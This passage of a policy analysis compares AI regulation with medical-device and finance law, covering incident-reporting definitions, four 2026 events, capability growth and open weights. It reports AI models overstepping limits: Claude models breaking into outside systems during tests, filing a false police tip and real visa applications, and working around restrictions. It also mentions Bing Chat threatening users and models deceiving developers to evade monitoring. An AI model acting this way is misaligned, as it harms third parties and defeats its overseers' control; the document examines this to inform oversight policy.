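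The main reply to the overshoot argument came the same day from TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies. In *Medizinprodukte*, it warned that the governments' position would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks and weakening requirements for AI. It suggested fewer and cheaper inspections for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower standards for everyone. Its members earn money from inspections, so it has as much at stake as the manufacturers do. The PIP case also shows a risk in its proposal, because a company that hides fraud successfully will appear to have an excellent record. The proposal would be safer if surprise visits and sample tests continued for everyone.

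The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the risk of device shortages partly to the small number of notified bodies and to manufacturers' poor preparation. Because these are problems of timing and capacity, the EU could have kept the same safety standards and avoided much of the disruption by first approving enough notified bodies, then applying the new rules to existing devices in stages, starting with the riskiest.

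There is therefore a strong case that Europe's procedures went too far, but a weaker one that its safety standards did. Some of the withdrawn devices were probably valuable, and others may have lacked good evidence that they worked, but the total number of withdrawals doesn't show how many were of each kind. A useful study would check, for each withdrawn device, whether doctors had an adequate alternative and whether patients did worse afterwards.

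The Commission also wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act, but negotiators for Parliament and national governments rejected this in May 2026. The Act's high-risk duties will still apply to AI-enabled devices, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, although the Commission will be able to limit those duties where device law gives equivalent protection.

### Device cybersecurity: eight years from guidance to duty

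The history of Section 524B of the US drug and device law is the closest match in medicine to the route many governments describe for AI. The FDA began with non-binding guidance, found that it lacked the authority it wanted, and asked Congress for a law.

The risk became widely known in 2011, when the security researcher Jay Radcliffe, who has diabetes, showed that he could interfere with his own insulin pump. The FDA issued its first general warning about device cybersecurity in June 2013. Its guidance of October 2014 recommended that manufacturers consider cyber risks while designing a device and describe their precautions when they apply to sell it. Further guidance in December 2016 recommended that manufacturers watch for new vulnerabilities in devices already in use and fix them.

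The 2016 guidance also used a form of protected reporting to encourage companies to disclose vulnerabilities. Manufacturers normally have to report certain safety corrections to the FDA. The agency said it did not intend to enforce this requirement for a serious vulnerability if nobody had died or suffered serious harm and the company told its customers within 30 days, fixed the problem within 60, and belonged to a group that shares information about cyber threats.

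The FDA's guidance was formally voluntary, but companies needed the agency's permission to sell most of the devices concerned, and reviewers could ask about cybersecurity before granting it. Manufacturers therefore had a much stronger reason to follow the guidance than AI developers usually have to follow government guidelines. But the FDA told Congress that no statute expressly required device makers to deal with cybersecurity, and the agency had the least leverage over devices already in use.

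#### Why Congress acted

No single accident explains section 524B. There were several scares:

- In 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using one model of infusion pump because an attacker could have changed the dose.
- The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted British hospitals and infected some medical equipment.
- Abbott's pacemaker recall followed three months later.

The FDA reported no confirmed injuries from hackers exploiting the pumps or the pacemakers. WannaCry disrupted patient care, but it spread through ordinary computer networks, and Congress did not pass a device law for another five and a half years. Concern built up over time and put device security on the agenda, and the FDA's lack of authority explains the content of the law better than any incident does. In April 2018 the agency said it was considering asking for the power to make companies list the software in their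 devices and design those devices to receive security updates, and the law later required both.

Members of Congress introduced a separate bill, the PATCH Act, in spring 2022. Similar text went into a bill renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA, but Congress removed it before passing that bill in September. The text became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a large government spending act. Like the LIBOR reforms, it was included in a bill that legislators were going to pass anyway.

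#### What manufacturers now have to do

Section 524B covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that applies to sell one has to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide updates, with urgent ones for critical problems;
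- give the FDA a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones.

The duties took effect on 29 March 2023. For the first six months, the FDA generally worked with companies to fix inadequate applications instead of rejecting them immediately. It can now refuse to accept an incomplete application, and failing to maintain the required security processes or provide the required updates is itself illegal. This is much more direct than the penalties Japan has proposed.

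The law applies only to new applications, including those for some changes to existing devices. A hospital can keep using an old scanner for 15 years, so many insecure devices will remain in use long after the duty began.

### How long the three laws took, and whether they worked

| | US device law | EU Medical Device Regulation | Section 524B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Cooper report, September 1970 | PIP withdrawal, March 2010 | FDA warning, June 2013 |
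| Law in force | May 1976 | May 2021 | March 2023 |
| Delay | 68 months | 134 months | 117 months |
| Alternative measure | 23 months from the end of US Dalkon Shield sales | 43 months from the PIP withdrawal to binding rules on supervising certifiers | 101 months from the first guidance |

Congress acted fairly quickly if the delay is measured from the end of American sales of the Dalkon Shield, but slowly if it is measured from the Cooper report. The Shield's entire period of sale in the United States fell between that report and the law. The European figure understates the wait for devices covered by the extended deadlines.

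None of the three cases had a formal trigger. Officials could have acted sooner on warnings, including the Cooper Committee's count of IUD injuries. In 2000 the FDA inspected PIP's factory and found serious manufacturing faults in a different type of implant, filled with salt water. It sent the company a warning letter, but European women continued to receive PIP implants for another ten years. When one country's regulator has useful evidence about a company that sells mainly in other countries, those countries may not hear about it or act on it.

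Only the cybersecurity case properly tests whether guidance changed conduct, and its evidence is weak. Some manufacturers set up ways for researchers to report vulnerabilities after the FDA recommended it. But the FDA still wanted a legal duty, which suggests it did not expect the rest to do so voluntarily. Companies may also have improved because hospitals started asking about security before buying.

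Some of the best evidence on whether stricter approval makes patients safer comes from comparing Europe with the United States before the recent reforms. In a 2016 *BMJ* study of 309 heart, bone and brain devices, Thomas Hwang and colleagues found that 27% of those approved first in the EU later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the rate was almost three times as high for the devices approved first in Europe. Companies may have taken their riskier designs to Europe first because approval there was easier, so some of the gap could reflect the devices themselves. Even then, the stricter system would have spared American patients some early failures, though they would also have waited longer for devices that worked.

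That comparison supports the demand for better clinical evidence, but it does not show whether the 2017 regulation has reduced harm. The Commission's evaluation ended in December 2024, when many older devices were still on sale under their old certificates. It is also too early to judge section 524B by patient injuries, since there were no confirmed injuries from hacked devices to reduce. A better measure would compare how long manufacturers take to fix known vulnerabilities in devices sold before and after March 2023.

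Weak regulation can reduce availability too. Almost every IUD had left the American market by 1986, mainly because lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield had frightened other manufacturers, including those with safer products. Robins, the Shield's maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1985 and eventually faced more than 327,000 claims. About 1% of American women aged 15 to 44 were using IUDs in 1995, compared with 14% in 2017. An assessment of strict rules should count both the devices they keep from patients and the devices patients lose when a badly regulated product destroys trust in its competitors.

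## AI incidents as triggers: detection, severity and attribution

AI incidents can be harder to find and explain than faulty implants, where doctors can examine the patient, or the rigging of LIBOR, where banks' submissions left a daily public record. Before an AI incident can trigger a law, somebody has to notice it, decide whether it was serious and establish that AI helped cause it. At least one of these steps proved difficult in each of four events in 2026. Although one of the events killed about 120 children, none of them clearly meets the definitions in the EU's or California's incident-reporting laws.

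### What the law counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

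The threshold is fairly low, since a single death is enough to meet it. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of the relevant terms vague or undefined.

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text of the main reporting rule. A company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must tell the national authority within 15 days of learning about a serious incident. It has ten days if someone died, and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The company must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Advance notice is useful because a routine update can destroy the evidence.

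It is unclear whether any company has to follow Article 73, the reporting rule, yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But amendments passed that summer postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it may technically apply already, but a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

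Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. This duty is separate from the one in Article 73, and the Commission's draft guidance on that article does not cover it (European Commission, 2025).

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises part of its definition of a "critical safety incident". In full, the definition covers four situations:

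- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

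Only the last of these can count before anyone is harmed. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that the AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes human control.

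| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | National authority | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
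| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests |
| Maximum penalty | Set by each country | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| In force in December 2026? | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

California also lets members of the public report incidents. According to Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. CalMatters (2025) reported that state officials can share reports with the legislature and governor, but that companies may redact what they call trade secrets. The state will publish its first summary in 2027.

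LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear what happens after a company files a report. If a government promises to legislate after a serious incident but keeps the reports secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether it has broken its promise.

### What incident databases count

Public databases could provide an independent check. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation. Anyone can submit a news article or other report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one they have already recorded. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* used this database to count 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

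The OECD's monitor relies much more on software. It scans the news and labels each event an "incident" if AI contributed to actual harm, or a "hazard" if harm was only plausible. A typical entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes how Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. AI wrote the summary, which carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

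Neither database measures how much harm AI does. If AI caused 1,000 harmful events every year, and the press covered 10% of them one year and 15% the next, a database built on press coverage would show a 50% rise with no change in the number of events. It could also show a fall while harm was rising, if editors lost interest in AI stories. A new reporting duty would also raise the count without any increase in harm, because companies would disclose incidents that they used to keep to themselves.

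A count can also rise because a company searches its own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found the three break-ins described in the OECD entry. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. These contained a fourth break-in from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious as these four.

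That last search comes closer to measuring how often break-ins happen than a database of news stories does, because Anthropic reported how many transcripts it examined. If every frontier developer repeated the same search each year, regulators could see whether break-ins were becoming more common per million transcripts. Regulators would still have to trust each company's model to recognise a break-in, or check a random sample themselves.

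Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable. Database editors usually know only what journalists and companies have published, which may not include what the AI did. A clause that brought binding rules into force automatically after, say, 500 database entries in a year would therefore depend partly on how many journalists cover AI. Incident databases are more useful for finding types of failure that officials had not thought of.

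### Four events in 2026

#### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip about a real case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description" in the area, but the site gave no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it not to fill in forms.

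The police had the tip in their records all along, but did not know an AI had written it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. California's system for public reports would not have helped, because the victim did not know there was anything to report.

A 15-day reporting deadline probably would not have helped either. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), which means it told the police within about two weeks. The deadlines in the EU and California start only when a company learns of an incident, so they do not penalise a company for taking months to notice one.

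The AI's causal role is unusually clear in this case, though Anthropic's loose instructions contributed. The harm was tiny because the tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact".

The official response was much larger than the harm. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model found and used the real form when a practice form failed to load. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair any damage. It called this "not optional"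 but, as Curi and her colleagues noted, did not explain how it would enforce the demand.

A few days later the task force put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, a form of the protected reporting discussed earlier, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. But on 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

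Anthropic's disclosures almost certainly explain the timing of the White House's demand, which came the same day. The disclosures explain less of the wider push for regulation, since the task force already existed and had signed a memorandum with the leading AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would let the government block dangerous models.

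#### The PHP flaws

On 21 October, volunteers and staff who maintain PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. Security researchers had reported them after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

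Details leaked before the fixes were ready. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first request resembling an attack reached a security firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the patch. Over roughly two days, OffSeq recorded attempts from nine internet addresses. Nobody could break into the decoys, so the data show attempts but not how often attacks succeeded elsewhere.

The severity of PHP2Shell is still disputed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks but no mass exploitation. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the emergency response worked. Comparing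 break-in rates at sites that patched immediately with those at sites that waited would help show which.

AI models helped find the flaws, which affect versions of PHP dating back to 2012, but did not create them. Their discovery let the maintainers fix them but also started the race between defenders and attackers. Even this role may be smaller than it looks. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the maintainers had known about a bug behind the emergency for two years. The leak was the most immediate cause of the emergency.

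#### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Everyone noticed these failures immediately.

Attribution was much harder. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to work on security flaws. Organisations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found, and hurried fixes can cause new failures.

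AI may therefore have contributed to the NSA outage, if an AI model found a flaw, an engineer rushed to repair it, and the repair broke something else. Whether AI would then have "indirectly" led to the outage depends on how long a chain of causes the EU's definition allows. There is no public evidence of even this weak link for most of the other outages.

#### The Minab school strike

The deadliest of the four events was a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. It took place during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. American forces were using Palantir's Maven targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

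Nobody disputes that the strike caused severe harm, but AI's role in it is contested. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

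Several of these accounts could be true at once. Software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if its database lists the building as a military site. A human may also approve every target without having enough time to check any of them properly. The records that could settle the matter include the date of the intelligence, what Maven displayed, how long the reviewer spent on it and who raised the warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

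### How different triggers would classify the events

Four governments could each promise a law after a different kind of incident. The first would act after any death to which AI contributed, and the second after AI contributed to losses of at least $1 billion. The third would act after an AI system escaped its operator's control, even if the system did no damage. The fourth would act after a near miss.

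| Event | Any death | $1 billion in losses | Loss of control | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | No | No | Arguably: the model acted in a way Anthropic did not intend, but its instructions allowed forms | Arguably: a believable tip could have misled detectives |
| PHP flaws | No known deaths | No reliable total | No | Yes, if finding a flaw with AI counts |
| November outages | No reported deaths | Possible, but AI's share is unknown | No evidence | Only if rushed repairs count as AI-related |
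| Minab strike | Yes, if AI contributed | Not a useful measure | No evidence | No, because the harm occurred |

The death trigger would not cover three of the events and might miss the fourth, the Minab strike. If the government waits for proof that AI contributed to the strike, it will depend on evidence controlled by the organisation with the most to lose from such a finding. If it acts on suspicion, it risks passing an AI law in response to a failure of ordinary intelligence work.

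A financial trigger is the most likely to cause a false alarm, because large outages are expensive and common even without AI. Suppose the November outages cost businesses $3 billion, of which hurried repairs of AI-found flaws caused $200 million. The total would pass the threshold, but the AI-related part would fall far short. A financial trigger would also count the cost of the building at Minab but not the harm to the children.

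The false tip would activate the loss-of-control trigger even though it did almost no harm. That would be a false alarm if the trigger is meant to respond to damage, but it would also be a real warning. Anthropic wrote that most of the behaviours it reported involved the model working around a restriction when it could not complete a task, and a model that does this with access to a hospital's computers could do far more damage. However, companies see many small departures from instructions, and the government would have to decide which ones should activate the trigger.

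The near-miss trigger would cover the most incidents, but treating the PHP flaws as an AI incident could be counterproductive. If a government responded by restricting the use of AI in security audits, defenders would have more trouble finding flaws, while criminals would ignore the restriction. A sensible definition of an AI incident would distinguish between harm that AI causes and danger that it reveals.

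The real legal definitions handle these cases no better. Neither the false tip nor the PHP flaws are known to have caused the kind of harm that either law requires. The EU's definition covers a disruption of infrastructure only if it is irreversible, so temporarily grounding planes does not qualify. The Minab strike killed more than 50 people, which passes California's threshold, but SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military purposes.

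A government that borrows one of these definitions for its escalation route should expect it to miss most of what the public thinks of as AI incidents. Japan's proposed duty to report serious harm may have the same problem. The definitions may still be reasonable, since a country may have good reasons to regulate military AI separately, and few people want a new statute after every minor error.

### Fixed thresholds or an investigator's judgement

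With a fixed threshold, companies know in advance what will happen, and ministers have less room to ignore an embarrassing incident. It is also easier to enforce in court. But someone still has to certify that AI caused the harm, as in the earlier hospital example. Companies can also dispute the numbers. If the threshold is $1 billion, a company has a reason to value the damage slightly lower, at $950 million for example.

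An independent investigator could look at how an incident happened and how bad it might have been. In the Philadelphia case, it could run the same task again with different instructions to test whether the model would have submitted the form if the instructions had forbidden it. In the PHP case, it could conclude that software maintainers need more money and that AI developers need no new duties.

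Judgement is especially important for near misses. Suppose a government receives 200 reports a year, and four of them reveal a dangerous weakness that existing rules cannot fix. An automatic rule that classifies 90% of each kind correctly would catch three or four of the dangerous cases, but it would also flag about 20 of the other 196, so about 84% of its alarms would be false. That error rate is acceptable for starting inquiries but far too high for triggering new laws.

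Aviation combines fixed rules with judgement. American law requires airlines to report, and the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate, accidents defined largely by deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage. The board then decides what caused the accident and what remedies to recommend. It cannot write regulations, but the transport secretary has to reply to its recommendations within 90 days. An AI law could likewise set a fixed rule for starting an investigation, extended to cover near misses, and a fixed deadline for the government to respond publicly.

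The main drawback is delay, because investigating a complicated accident often takes a year or more. Meanwhile, a developer might release several more models with the same weakness. The investigator would therefore need to publish interim findings, and a minister would need some power to act on them before the full cause is known.

It would also need access to companies' records. Anthropic found its fourth break-in, which its own search had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model. Both cases relied on a company's willingness to cooperate, which Japanese officials found they could not count on. LawAI points out that California's SB 53 does not protect outside testers from retaliation, which leaves them more exposed than employees.

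Military incidents would be the hardest to investigate. The Minab records are probably classified, and an agency that oversees commercial AI would have no authority to demand them. Giving its investigators security clearances would solve part of the problem, but legislators would also have to require the Pentagon to cooperate. Otherwise the government would rely on the armed forces to decide whether their own use of AI had triggered the law.

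## Where the comparison with finance and medical devices fails for frontier AI

Britain regulated LIBOR years late, and the United States regulated contraceptive devices too late for thousands of women, but both governments still had a chance to fix their rules. Five conditions helped them: society could recover from the harm, legislators could catch up with the product, somebody could withdraw it, the firms responsible were within legal reach, and a competent regulator existed. Finance and medical devices each met some of these conditions only partly. Frontier AI meets them less well, especially where the possible harm is greatest.

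| Condition | Finance | Medical devices | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society can recover | Mostly: banks can repay money | Yes, though many patients cannot | Yes for the incidents so far; doubtful for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control |
| Legislators can catch up | Yes: LIBOR worked in much the same way for years | Yes, slowly | Doubtful: developers replace models within months |
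| Somebody can withdraw the product | Slowly: LIBOR took years to replace | Partly: removing an implant takes surgery | Yes if the model runs only on its developer's servers; no if others have the weights |
| Firms are within reach | Mostly | Partly: Robins kept selling the Dalkon Shield abroad | Mostly for American law; much less for other countries |
| A competent regulator exists | Yes, but LIBOR was outside its mandate | Yes, but with weak powers before 1976 | The EU can fine developers; most expert bodies rely on cooperation |

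### Recovery, reach and expertise

Most AI harm resembles the harm in finance or medicine. Fraud victims can get their money back, and a country can survive a four-day hospital shutdown and pass a law afterward, though the law comes too late for the patients who died.

The comparison fails for harm on the scale of a pandemic. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses Covid-19 as a reference point, citing estimates that it caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. The lost output is more than 200 times what British banks repaid for mis-sold payment protection insurance. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the paper, thought in 2024 that even the best models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risks from its models were low,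 because the models passed most of the quick tests, but it could not show that the risks were high either (Anthropic, 2026).

Regulators' power over frontier AI companies varies by country. American authorities can act against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at home. Japan plans to apply its rules to foreign providers too, but will struggle to enforce them against a company with no staff or assets there. Medical device regulation had the same weakness in the PIP breast implant case.

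Governments' expertise in AI has grown faster than their legal power over it. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against 15 policies that would help governments learn about AI risks, such as registering models and reporting incidents. Britain and Canada each had a government AI institute but none of the other 14 policies. The EU had at least part of every policy but one. The comparison is out of date, notably for the United States, where California has since required incident reports.

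Even a well-informed regulator may struggle to reach a conclusion. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators got extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They published their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator with the same access could see this evidence, but parliament and the public would have to trust the regulator's interpretation. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

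### How far models move during a delay

LIBOR went from settlement to regulation in nine months, which was fast for financial law but would be slow for frontier AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here is the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete tasks at which it succeeds half the time.

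If the length of the tasks that models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow roughly sixfold during a nine-month delay and roughly a hundredfold during a two-year delay. If a model could do an eight-hour task when an incident happened, its successors could do 45-hour tasks after nine months and tasks of about 800 hours, or five months of full-time work, after two years.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gave slower estimates.

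| Doubling time | Increase over 9 months | Increase over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 6 times | 100 times |
| 131 days (January 2026 estimate, using data since 2023) | 4 times | 48 times |
| 196 days (January 2026 estimate, using all the data) | 2.6 times | 13 times |

These figures illustrate how far models could advance while legislators work. They do not forecast risk, because a model that can finish a task a hundred times as long is not a hundred times as dangerous. Software may also be a special case. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research group Epoch AI, found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that other skills might not have sped up as much. The formula also gives meaningless results over long periods, such as an increase of more than 100 billion times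 over the 134 months between the PIP withdrawal and Europe's new device law.

Even the slowest estimate is a problem for a law that names particular tests or amounts of computation. Research has the same difficulty. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models would help people do dangerous biology, and says more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

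General duties stay relevant longer than specific ones. A requirement to report incidents, keep records and admit inspectors applies equally well to a model that nobody had imagined when parliament voted. The American device cybersecurity law, for example, requires manufacturers to maintain a process for fixing vulnerabilities without listing the vulnerabilities. Legislators can therefore catch up with parts of the problem.

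### What a clean record can prove

People who want to wait before passing binding laws often point out that no AI catastrophe has happened. How reassuring that is depends on how many chances there have been for one.

Suppose each use of a model has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses in a row without one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves

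(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

A million uses without a catastrophe would leave an upper bound of three catastrophes per million uses. If people then used the model a billion times a year, that bound would still allow up to 3,000 catastrophes a year. This hardly matters for a minor fault, because engineers would notice the first few cases and fix it.

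A clean safety record is weaker evidence when it covers few trials. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successful flights cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Frontier AI's safety record is closer to the space shuttle's before Challenger than a million uses would suggest, because those uses are not independent. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and a million requests from office workers are little evidence of what happens when one competent terrorist asks for help. Counting releases may make more sense. If developers had released 40 frontier models without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk of one would be about 7% per release, and lowering that bound to one in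 10,000 would take around 30,000 releases without a catastrophe. Each new model also differs from the earlier models that make up the record.

A government that waits for a catastrophe may also wait a long time and learn nothing. If the risk were 2% a year, which most people would consider intolerable, there would still be an 82% chance of ten years without a catastrophe.

Medical trials, like tests of AI models, miss rare harms because their samples are too small. But a faulty implant injures one patient at a time, so a regulator who investigates the first ten injuries can protect the next 10,000 patients. If someone used frontier AI to engineer a pandemic, that first incident may cause most of the harm before a regulator can learn from it.

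The true risk could still be zero, because the bound is not an estimate. A clean record can no more rule out an absurd danger than a real one, so anyone who wants to restrict a model needs some other reason to think it is dangerous.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it in minutes. This is far easier than removing a medical implant, though customers who depend on the model may suffer.

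AI researcher Nathan Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer releases the weights for anyone to download and run. The developer can later delete its own copy but not the others, which work without an internet connection, and it usually has no list of who holds them. The Carnegie Endowment paper explains that people with the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run and modify them just as freely.

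The best open models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open release and the first time a publicly available closed model achieved the same score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its Chinese developer released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because a month had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between an ability's first appearance and its open release could be longer.

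Other measures also give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months for the length of tasks that models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at cybersecurity.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be a better guide, since developers cannot train their models on the questions.

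Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model on 1 January, and parliament immediately passes a law that takes effect nine months later, on 1 October. With a lag like Kimi's, an open model with the same ability would be available for download by early March, and with a lag like Ergo's, by late June. The law would take effect at about the same time as the open model's release only if the longest estimate of the lag were right. A law prompted by an incident would come even later, because someone would first have to use the ability to cause harm.

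A late law could still stop companies from releasing more dangerous successors. The lag between closed and open models also helps defenders, who can use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable open one. They will have to act quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a case in which an open model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

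Banning open weights altogether would deprive people of useful tools. Mozilla, which favours open models, gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that works on a phone with no signal. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that some risks may justify stronger safeguards on closed models without justifying the loss of open ones. That seems right for moderate risks. But if a model could help a novice kill millions of people, the fact that released weights cannot be recalled is a good reason to demand proof of safety before release.

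### How much evidence to demand before acting

In 2024 the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A chatbot that repeats instructions from a library book, for example, adds little marginal risk.

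Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is biased, partly because AI companies control so much of it. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. A government that waits for better evidence may never get it, because companies have no reason to produce it.

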